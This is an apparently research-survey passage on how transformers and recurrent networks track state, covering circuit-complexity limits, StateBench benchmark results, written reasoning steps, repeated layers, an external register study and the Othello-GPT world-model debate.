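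A low sharing factor also coincided with poor length generalization. On strings twice as long as the longest in training, the transformers closed at most 4% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy. The LSTM was perfectly accurate when every state was labelled and there were at most 20 states. The double-length test is somewhat unfair to the transformer, since GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training string. This does not affect the measurements of how much data the models need, which used only lengths that occurred in training.

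### The four levels of StateBench

The StateBench experiments compare transformers with gated linear networks at each level of the algebraic hierarchy. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained networks of 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on programs with up to 64,000. The researchers made all four versions of each program from one source, with the same number of variables and the updates in the same places, so the versions differed in little except the kind of update.

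| Level | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Failed on longer programs | Correct up to 64,000 updates | Correct up to 64,000 updates |
| Aperiodic | Failed on longer programs | Correct up to 64,000 updates | Correct up to 64,000 updates |
| Solvable | Failed on longer programs | Correct up to 64,000 updates | Correct up to 64,000 updates |
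| General | Not fully learned at training lengths | Failed soon after 256 updates | Worked up to about 2,500 updates |

Transformers without position encodings failed as soon as programs exceeded the training length. Those with rotary encodings, which represent relative positions, worked up to about ten times that length. Both eventually failed, even on the R-trivial level, where C-RASP and the R-trivial theory predict success. Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet behaved much like their recurrent layers.

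The middle column is surprising because the solvable tasks involve counting modulo a fixed number, which Grazzi and colleagues had proved impossible for such networks in exact arithmetic. The paper shows that rounding can remove this limit. Take the matrix with rows (16, 12)/25 and (12, 9)/25, which has no negative eigenvalues. In exact arithmetic, applying it a second time changes nothing. But if the network rounds every product to the nearest multiple of 1/25, applying the matrix repeatedly alternates the state between (9, 8)/25 and (10, 7)/25. Such a network can therefore compute parity, but the experiments do not show that the trained networks did so by rounding.

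The paper also measured the fraction of updates that could affect the final answer if changed. The median was 0.08 for the R-trivial and aperiodic programs and about 0.75 for the other two levels. On the general level, networks made more errors on programs where this fraction was higher. Real Python functions from a code-understanding benchmark clustered at both extremes, so ordinary code contains some highly sensitive tracking. Training on the least sensitive programs first made almost no difference.

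Existing language models did worse than the networks trained for the task. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid had to choose among five possible final states. The paper presented every program in six forms, including code, spreadsheet instructions and people moving between rooms, and reported each model's results on its best form. Both models did well on the R-trivial level and got about 90% on the aperiodic one. On the general level, they did no better than guessing at every length tested, from eight updates up. The depth limit cannot explain failure on programs as short as eight updates. Olmo Hybrid failed even though its layers can also swap values.

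Four proprietary models released in September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the two easier levels. Their accuracy on both the solvable and the general level collapsed once programs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

### How much the circuit bound explains

Experiments seldom show transformers doing well on solvable tasks and badly on non-solvable ones, with the difference growing as inputs get longer. We would expect that pattern if the limit from circuit complexity caused most of these failures. Transformers fail on parity, on the lamp and on (ab + aabb)*, all of which are in TC0. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, they needed more layers on longer lists for the solvable group A4 × Z5 as well as for the non-solvable group A5.

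The closest match to the prediction is in StateBench, where transformers fully learned the training lengths on every level except the general one. But those programs had at most 256 updates, and the theorem leaves success possible at every fixed length.

Most of the observed failures are therefore failures of learning. C-RASP predicts many of them, and sensitivity explains why parity is especially hard to learn. Neither accounts for the failures on R-trivial programs, where a suitable solution exists and is not sensitive.

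What might help depends on the cause of the failure. Scaling attention by log n completely fixed the failure on the first-symbol task, and labelling every state let Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer learn parity on strings of up to 30 symbols. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the architecture imposes a circuit limit on composing permutations of five objects, and no change in training can remove it.

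## Written reasoning steps, repeated layers and external registers

The depth limit applies to a transformer that answers in a single pass. A model that reasons in writing runs a new pass for every symbol it writes, and each pass can use the symbols already written. The number of layers between the question and the answer therefore grows with the length of the reasoning.

### Carrying the state in text

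Suppose a transformer reads a list of room swaps and then writes the arrangement after each swap. It writes each arrangement as five digits, which give the rooms of Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve in that order. They start at 12345. If Ann and Cara swap, then Cara and Eve, then Ann and Ben, the model writes 32145, 32541 and 23541. It can compute each entry from only the previous entry and one swap.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer with log precision and a fixed number of layers can simulate any finite automaton by writing out its states one at a time. After reading n input symbols, the transformer writes n states and then the answer. At each step, it reads the current state from the last symbol it wrote, uses attention to retrieve the next input symbol, and looks up the transition with a small network.

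The hard part is fetching the right input symbol. Input position t can compute 1/t by attending equally to all positions so far. When the network writes state t, it computes the same number by averaging over only the symbols it has written. Layer normalisation then scales the vector (1/t, 1, −1/t, −1) to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if they come from the same t and smaller otherwise, so attention can pick out the matching swap.

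This construction keeps the state in the text. The state meets the causal condition, which an ideal parallel scan does not, because changing one written arrangement changes every later one. A trained model is less predictable because it still has access to the original swaps and may not rely on what it wrote. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, a user asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model wrote in its reasoning that it had chosen 42, but it answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

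Extra symbols add depth only if they carry intermediate results, which the model can then feed back into its first layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use this to explain an earlier experiment in which models did no better with a row of dots than when answering directly. Dots or blank symbols can still help with some tasks, because they give each layer more working space for parallel computation.

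Li and colleagues also trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects. Shallow networks solved the task when they wrote out the partial products. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Written steps also give the network more labels to learn from, so the researchers trained other networks to output the same partial products at the input positions, without reading them back. These networks did not solve the task, so the extra labels alone do not explain the improvement.

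### How power grows with the number of steps

The table gives the known limits for transformers with log precision and a fixed number of layers. P is the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

| Written steps for n input symbols | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every finite automaton, and every problem a Turing machine solves in linear time |
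| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a circuit can check every possible text at once. If a transformer writes ten symbols, each 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible texts. For each one, the circuit checks in parallel whether the transformer would have written every symbol given the ones before it. Exactly one text passes, and its last symbol is the answer. With c log₂ n binary symbols there are nᶜ texts, so the circuit's size stays polynomial. The method fails for n symbols because checking all 2ⁿ texts would require a circuit of exponential size.

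Merrill and Sabharwal originally showed only that problems transformers can solve with logarithmically many reasoning steps need at most logarithmic memory. Li and colleagues tightened this bound to TC0, so the advantage of linear over logarithmic steps for composing permutations of five objects depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. No conjecture is needed if numbers have a fixed number of bits and the hardware rounds after every addition. Li and colleagues proved that such transformers stay in AC0 with up to logarithmically many steps, so they cannot compute parity, while linearly many steps are enough to simulate any automaton. Their construction allows a different network for each input length.

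Polynomially many steps are enough to solve every problem in P because the text can record more than an automaton's state. To simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape, the transformer writes down each change to the tape. Attention then finds the latest change at the position the machine is reading. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, describes the usual method as storing the state and the tape in generated symbols.

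*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that additional steps keep adding power even when their number already exceeds linear in the input length n. For any ε > 0, some problems can be solved with about n^(1+ε) steps but not with a number proportional to n. The proof does not rely on an unproven conjecture, because it builds on the theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems in more time. It does not cover fewer than n steps, so it does not settle whether tracking permutations requires written steps.

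### Learning a hidden parity

Written steps can also make a task easier to learn, even when a network could express the answer without them. The main proofs concern a harder version of parity, in which only a secret subset of the bits counts. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets.

Wen, Lin and colleagues proved in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) that a one-layer transformer can express such a function in a single pass. But if training has limited memory and goes through the data a fixed number of times, learning the function takes a number of examples exponential in the size of the secret subset. With written steps, a number of examples nearly linear in the input length is enough.

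If the input is 01010 and the secret bits are the first, second and fourth, the steps are the running parities 0, 1 and 0. No single input bit helps predict the final answer, because the other secret bits are random. But each step depends only on the previous step and one secret bit, so that bit stands out during training. By the theorem, attention should settle almost entirely on it. In experiments with 30-bit inputs and four-layer networks, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of secret bits when the steps were left out, and linearly when they were included.

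Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, combined the k secret bits in pairs, then combined the results in pairs. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn every step in a single gradient update if it receives the correct earlier steps during training. If it has to use its own earlier steps, errors build up, but with a filter that stops it from building on uninformative results, it can learn the task in log₂ k updates. In their experiments with 64-bit inputs and 32 secret bits, training with the correct steps and training with the filter both worked. Training on the answer alone failed, as did training on the network's own steps without the filter.

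The training steps help partly because they reveal the secret subset. Each running parity adds one bit from that subset to the previous parity, so many examples together show which bits belong to it. Ordinary parity uses every bit, so there is no subset to find, and these theorems therefore do not explain why transformers fail to extend it to longer strings.

### Repeating layers

A network can also gain depth without writing anything, by running the same layers several times. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), a block of eight layers runs about log₂ n times for an input of length n, followed by nine other layers. The paper proves that such a network can solve any yes-or-no task that a finite automaton can. For 1,000 swaps, the block runs ten times, for a total of 89 layers.

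The network runs a parallel scan but, unlike the construction of Liu and colleagues, uses the same weights at every input length. Most of the block computes which positions to combine in the current round. If every layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for an input of n symbols, so 32 layers cover up to 64 symbols and 80 layers cover about 262,000.

Merrill and Sabharwal compared repeating layers with two other ways of adding computation. A fixed-depth network stays in TC0 if it gains only polynomially more width or blank symbols, or only logarithmically many written steps. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, repeating layers logarithmically many times can solve problems that the same number of written steps cannot. For 1,000 swaps, the known method with written steps takes about 1,000 consecutive passes, while repeating layers takes ten repetitions.

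With polynomially many written steps, a network can solve every problem in P. A network with logarithmic depth cannot solve the hardest of these unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm, which most complexity theorists doubt. A low-depth network may also need a much longer input. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that 32 layers can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph of up to 64 points, but their construction adds n³ blank symbols for n points, or 262,144 for 64 points.

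To test the comparison of depth and width, they trained ordinary transformers, without repeated layers, on 100 million sequences of permutations from A5. For each model size, they recorded the longest prefix on which the best run was at least 95% accurate. With width fixed at 512, the number of layers needed for n permutations was about 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so doubling the length took about five more layers. With depth fixed at six, doubling the width added only about seven permutations to that prefix.

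These fits predict that a 24-layer network can track about 310 permutations and that a six-layer network would need a width of more than 10¹⁴ to match it. The exact numbers depend on the training set-up. The depth formula predicts about 31 permutations for eight layers, but the eight-layer network of He and colleagues tracked about 110.

In a network with repeated layers, the activations hold the state, and at most positions the arrangement is finished only after several repetitions. Mozer and colleagues point out that repeating layers does not allow indefinite tracking. If each state depends on the previous one in an arbitrary way, it must be computed in a higher layer than the previous one, so a long enough sequence needs more layers than any fixed number of repetitions provides. The alternative is to feed a deep layer's result back to a shallow layer at the next symbol. Training must then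 process the sequence in order, which gives up the transformer's main speed advantage.

### Training written steps back into the layers

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, tested whether a network that has learned to write its steps can learn to solve the task without writing them. They first trained transformers to write every intermediate state, then removed the states from the training data one at a time, starting with the earliest, until the transformers had to give the final state immediately.

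The tasks were counters modulo various numbers and permutations of three objects, with 15 to 25 updates. Four-layer networks trained on the final state alone failed, while those that wrote their steps succeeded. Gradually removing the written steps often produced networks that exceeded 95% accuracy without writing anything. Some of these networks had only one layer, so they cannot have been applying one update per layer. Extra width also helped more than extra depth when the total number of parameters was held about constant.

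Counters modulo a prime were the hardest to internalise. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because a network can split other counters into parts, as when counting modulo 15 reduces to counting modulo 3 and modulo 5. They proved that a suitable network needs width proportional to the sum of the prime-power factors, which is 8 for a counter modulo 15 and 13 for one modulo 13. This bound does not fully explain the results, because the sum for a counter modulo 16 is 16, yet that counter was easier to internalise than the one modulo 13.

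The internalised networks were also less reliable on unusual inputs. When the researchers changed the distribution of the inputs' total, networks that wrote their steps did almost as well as before, but far fewer of the internalised ones passed the 95% threshold. In two runs shown in detail, accuracy on unusual inputs fell as more written steps were removed. The light-switch shortcuts failed in a similar way when the proportion of ones changed. The internalised networks held the state in their activations instead of in the text, but they computed it in a different and more fragile way.

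Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can internalise the hidden parity task exactly. It first learns the running parities, then learns to output the final one directly, and it is correct on every input. The proof gives the network a fixed function that distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, so the network only has to learn which bits to include in the parity. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the depth limit still prevents any fixed-depth network from internalising the composition of five-object permutations at every length.

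### The room-swap study

Lee compared written reasoning with a third arrangement, in which the language model only reads the events and a separate program keeps the state. Lee works for Attractor Dynamics, which is developing this method. The company has released evaluation records but not the trained components or the training recipe.

In the study, Qwen3.8-27B got 3 of 100 two-permutation products right without visible reasoning and 96 with it. With written reasoning, it also solved every list of 8, 16 and 32 permutations. It used about 230 to 250 tokens per permutation. At 64 permutations, it got 24 of 25 final states right, but it got only 6 of 8 sequences entirely right at 128 permutations and 1 of 4 at 256. It never reached its output limit, so these were errors in the reasoning itself.

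The room-swap documents were in Korean, with five documents at each length. A model had to place all five people correctly. The table shows results for 1,000 swaps, with median reasoning-token counts where the paper reports them. The last column shows results when the models extracted the swaps and a program composed them.

| Model | Solved by reasoning alone | Reasoning tokens | Solved with the program |
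|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 27,661 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 24,906 | Not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 5 | 15,534 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 of 5 | 11,289 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 5 | – | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 of 5 | – | Not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 of 5 | Reached the 32,768-token limit | 5 of 5 |

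Five documents are a small sample, since a model that solves only 55% of such documents has about a 5% chance of solving all five. One of the five also happened to end with everyone back in their starting rooms, so answering as if nobody had moved would have been correct.

The token counts fit the theory that the number of written steps needed for tracking grows in proportion to the length. Sonnet used 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 per swap. GPT-6.1 Sol used 2,389, 8,169 and 15,534, so it used fewer tokens per swap on the longest documents. According to the theorem, one written symbol per swap is enough.

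To use the separate program, Lee split each document into blocks of 50 lines and had the model list the pair in each line. The program, which Lee calls a register, stores the arrangement as a single integer and updates it from the multiplication table of S5. Because the models could read the blocks in parallel, Sonnet's median time on a 1,000-swap document fell from 136 seconds to 10, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 314 to 28. Estimated cost fell by 55% for Sonnet and 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

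The register composes the swaps without error, but misreading a single line can make the answer wrong. Two 4-billion-parameter models solved every document of 100 and 300 swaps but only three of five with 1,000, although they misread only 1 of 4,950 lines and 2 of 5,000. To have a 99% chance of reading all 1,000 lines correctly, a model can misread only about one line in 100,000.

Lee also trained a small component that reads events from the activations of a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It read all 43,687 events correctly in each of 299 test sequences. On a new machine, it misread one event across 299 further sequences, which put it below the study's reliability target. The error occurred at event 278, and the register was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end because later permutations never cancel an error. The register can instead keep several possible arrangements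 after an uncertain reading, like a predictor with a belief state. In a replay of 24 recorded errors, this prevented the system from labelling any wrong state as exact, but in long sequences it left between 74% and 99.7% of positions without an exact state.

The swap documents are an easy test of reading. A simple text-matching rule and a program that applied the swaps solved all 15, taking about a quarter of a millisecond on the longest. On 500 free-form comments from software projects, a specially trained model identified the recorded change only 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that used how often each value occurs. On questions about long conversations, adding the register lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy from 94.7% to 86.0%.

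With a register, the complete system tracks the arrangement, but the language model does not have to. If the model is given only lines 951 to 1,000, it lacks the earlier swaps, so who is in which room cannot be determined from those lines.

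## What the depth limits say about world state inside language models

Lee's register keeps the arrangement outside the language model. Researchers have argued for longer about whether a language model tracks the world it describes by itself, and two general arguments lead to opposite answers. The prediction argument starts from the models' success:

1. Nobody can predict certain texts correctly without knowing the state of the world they describe.
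2. Language models predict such texts correctly.
3. Language models therefore track that state.

The depth argument starts from the circuit bound:

1. A transformer with log precision and a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0.
2. If TC0 and NC1 differ, tracking five objects through any series of swaps is not in TC0.
3. Such a transformer therefore cannot track state.
4. When a language model appears to track state, the appearance is an illusion.

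Few researchers defend either argument in exactly this form. Toshniwal and colleagues came close to the prediction argument in 2021. They trained a language model on chess moves and inferred from its predictions that it appeared to track the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, point out that this work did not examine the model's internal representations. In their permutation study, Li and colleagues write that language models show behaviours that "appear to require tracking the unobserved state of an evolving world", but also mention that state tracking may be an illusion.

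*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which something calls out legal moves in your Othello game, and you then find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The conclusion is that the caller "must be keeping track of the board state". That conclusion is based on the seeds as well as the correct calls, so it is safer than an argument from correct predictions alone.

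Merrill and colleagues come closest to the depth argument. They write that S4 and Mamba "cannot truly track state" and share the limits of transformers. But they call these models' state an illusion only "as far as their expressive power is concerned", and their example requires correct answers "for all possible swap sequences". The fourth step of the depth argument has neither restriction.

### Success on average

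The first premise of the prediction argument holds wherever the text reveals the state, because a correct predictor must then respond differently to histories in different Nerode classes. The second premise is weaker, because tests measure average accuracy on a sample, and a model can have a high average while regularly making errors on rare, long series of events.

Suppose a model always places Ann correctly after at most 100 swaps but guesses at random among the five rooms after more than 100. If one question in 1,000 has more than 100 swaps, the model is right 99.92% of the time. It has a 45% chance of a perfect score on a 1,000-question test, even though it cannot track lists of more than 100 swaps.

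Even perfect prediction would leave the conclusion ambiguous, since a transformer can wait for the question and may never represent the full arrangement.

### How many events a given depth can cover

The circuit bound concerns exact answers to all inputs of all lengths in a single pass, and its extension to average accuracy holds only as the lists grow without limit. A deployed model has a maximum input length, so it can receive only finitely many lists. The bound is compatible with a model answering every input in a finite set correctly in a single pass, so the third step of the depth argument does not follow for a deployed model.

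The table shows three calculations of how many events a given number of layers can cover. One assumes an ideal scan, which doubles its reach with every layer. Another uses the result, proved by Merrill and Sabharwal, that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n events. The last column uses their formula for trained A5 networks.

| Layers | Ideal scan | Proved construction | Fit to trained networks |
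|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 events | 2 | About 40 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8 | About 180 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 256 | About 3,200 |

The ideal scan assumes that every layer composes two neighbouring blocks without error, and it leaves no layers for reading the names in each sentence or producing the answer. The proved construction needs four layers per round, partly because it also has to find the right blocks and erase old results. It gives a lower bound on what each depth can do, and the trained networks did better at every depth in the table. The last entry for the trained networks is an extrapolation, since the largest network had 24 layers and the longest lists had 1,024 permutations. These networks also trained only on A5, while a language model has to use its layers for other tasks too.

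Forty ideal layers could track more events than any language model can read. Models fail on much shorter sequences, so their failures must come partly from what they have learned and how they use their layers. The asymptotic bound cannot explain a failure on two events, such as Qwen3.8-27B's when it answered without visible reasoning. A lack of depth might cause a failure on 1,000 events, but the theorem cannot show that it does.

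### The dispute over Othello

Researchers have debated these questions most concretely using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves gives only the squares where discs land, so a predictor has to work out the colours. A game has at most 60 moves, so the circuit bound does not apply.

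Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network on games that never opened with the move C5, excluding a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%.

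They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. A linear probe was wrong on at least 20% of squares, while a probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%. On an untrained transformer, the same kind of one-hidden-layer probe was wrong on about 26%.

Finally, they edited the activations so that the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in training, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

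*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises a familiar worry about flexible probes: "perhaps the probe computed the board, rather than the model". The poor result on the untrained transformer counts against this, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) made it much less likely. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour. A linear probe then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% when discs were labelled black or white.

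The labels matter because a disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. Working out the color from these two facts is a parity calculation, which no weighted sum of them can do. Adding a single vector at each layer also flipped a disc, with 0.10 errors on average. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the owner of its disc as separate parts of the representation.

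#### One algorithm or many local rules

These results do not show how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule applies when a player takes A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It makes the network more likely to label B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong if B4 or C4 already belonged to the player who made the move, and later layers then have to correct the error.

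The legal moves also seem to come from local rules. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For 75% of these patterns, the researchers found a single neuron in one of three later layers that almost perfectly detected a group of patterns including that one. The bag of heuristics is their best guess, but they say they cannot rule out that the network also learned one compact algorithm.

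A reader of the post objected that any fast parallel computation looks like this from inside. Each gate in a shallow circuit for adding numbers makes only a simple local check, but together the gates carry out an algorithm. The reader said the heuristics would also be an algorithm if a short description could generate all of them. This condition resembles the uniformity requirement for circuits.

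*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the common view that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, and that this became more common towards the end. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so they suggest that it uses several methods at once.

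#### Othello boards as Nerode classes

When every legal move is equally likely, two histories that lead to the same board with the same player to move belong to the same Nerode class. Histories that lead to different boards can also share a class. Once a disc's colour can no longer affect any later move, boards that differ only in that colour belong to the same class. All finished games form one class, whatever the final colours.

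A predictor therefore needs less than the full board late in the game. This may partly explain why Othello-GPT can find legal moves before its representation of the board is complete, though Nanda and colleagues did not test whether the missing squares still mattered.

Accurate probes are good evidence that the network distinguishes boards, and the edits are good evidence that it uses those distinctions. Neither shows that it merges different histories that lead to the same board into one internal state. Li and colleagues edited only the activations at the latest move and checked only the next prediction, so their experiment does not show whether an altered disc would stay altered after another move.

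The bag of heuristics is a claim about how the network works, which Nerode classes do not depend on. Othello has finitely many games, so a large enough collection of local rules could in principle give the correct class after every one. If each top choice has an independent 0.01% chance of being illegal, about 0.6% of 60-move games contain at least one illegal choice. The network is therefore very accurate but does not implement the rules exactly.

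In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, not just whether its top choice was legal. That total was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes on the activations could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move broke. Information about legality can therefore be easy to read from the activations even when the network still gives illegal moves some probability.

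The championship model failed the tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and Cao and colleagues suspect that such a model memorises patterns in its training games. Earlier moves can reveal how the players tend to play, so a good predictor of expert moves might treat two routes to the same board differently, which could explain part of the failure. But this does not explain illegal moves, and most of the model's games became invalid when researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones.

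#### When the same moves lead to different boards

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. Many move sequences are legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello but lead to different boards. After such a sequence, an ideal predictor needs both boards and the probability of each game, so its causal state is not a single board.

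The mixed model predicted both games well, scoring 0.991 and 0.983 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probes, so the network had not built a separate model for each game. With a variant whose rules differed more from ordinary Othello, the network settled on one game early instead of maintaining both.

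Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues call a representation a world model if it is sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state. Taken literally, this definition includes even the list of moves. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires an internal state that changes in approximately the same way as the world does. The Othello probes and edits are strong evidence that the network contains a readable board that affects its predictions, but much weaker evidence that it carries a board from move to move.

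### The topological argument

A transformer cannot build each new board from the last finished one the way a player does. If it completes each board in layer six, layer six at the next move cannot use the previous board, because attention there reads only what earlier layers produced. Layer seven can read the previous board, but the current one is already complete by then.

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (April 2026), Mozer and colleagues turn this observation into a general argument that does not rely on circuit complexity. If a network computes each state from the previous one, it must compute each state in a higher layer than the one before, so a long enough text uses up all the layers.

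Problems can also begin long before that. In one example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash advised against wearing sandals at a river bank, then said that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. Their favoured explanation is that the model settles on a meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers, so shallow layers cannot use that meaning when they process the next question. Lepori and colleagues had earlier found such a delay in Gemma 2 9B and linked it to errors.

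Unlike the circuit bound, this delay could in principle make a model fail on a sequence of only two events. If the model does not recognise what each permutation does until its upper layers, it may have too few layers left to combine them. Lee's results do not test this explanation.

Mozer and colleagues themselves concede several points that a defender of transformers can use:

- **A network can combine updates before it knows the state.** A parallel scan does this. Mozer and colleagues answer that proofs of this kind show only that a solution exists, not that training finds it. Networks trained on permutations do learn scan-like solutions, but only up to a certain length.
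- **Attention can often look up the answer.** Recurrent networks in the 1990s had trouble remembering one early bit across a long gap. A transformer just retrieves it from the input.
- **A network can split the state into parts.** If Ann and Ben move independently, it can update their locations separately, though this is harder when they swap rooms.
- **Written reasoning returns deep results to the first layer.** Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for ordinary, automatic inferences, since people don't need to remind themselves constantly how two characters in a book are related. That is an objection about efficiency and resemblance to human thought, and it does not limit what the whole system can compute.

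Othello also shows that the argument's assumption about step-by-step updates matters. Applying one move per layer would take up to 60 layers, but Othello-GPT has eight and almost always chooses a legal move. It also cannot be running a simple table-based scan, because a table for the combined effect of several moves would need a row for each of about 7 × 10²⁹ arrangements of discs. The combined effect of several room swaps, by comparison, is one of only 120 permutations. The local rules found by Lin and colleagues are a plausible way around both problems, though they produce occasional errors.

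Mozer and colleagues regard the bank example as evidence of a fundamental limit, but they also report that newer, more powerful models are much less likely to make that mistake. If the error becomes rare without a change to the basic architecture, then training or size can reduce it, unless the newer models avoid it by reasoning in writing. The topological argument is strongest where the updates cannot be combined, looked up or split, and where the text is long compared with the number of layers.

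### Claims about a particular model

Suppose a 60-layer transformer answers yes-or-no questions about room swaps in a single pass. The table lists claims someone might make about it and what the depth limits imply for each.

| Claim | What the limits imply |
|---|---|
| It is right after every list of up to 1,000 swaps | Permitted, since the proved construction needs only 45 layers |
| It would stay right at every length if only its input window grew | Forbidden if its numbers have a fixed number of bits; with log precision, forbidden if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
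| It fails on two swaps because of the circuit bound | Forbidden, because the bound excludes no single length |
| It fails on 1,000 swaps because it has too few layers | Possible, but the bound is no evidence for it |
| It contains a readable arrangement and uses it to answer | Untouched |
| It makes the same predictions after equivalent histories | Untouched |
| It relies on local rules instead of a scan | Untouched for any fixed length |
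| It could track longer lists by writing out each arrangement | Untouched, because the limits cover only a single pass |
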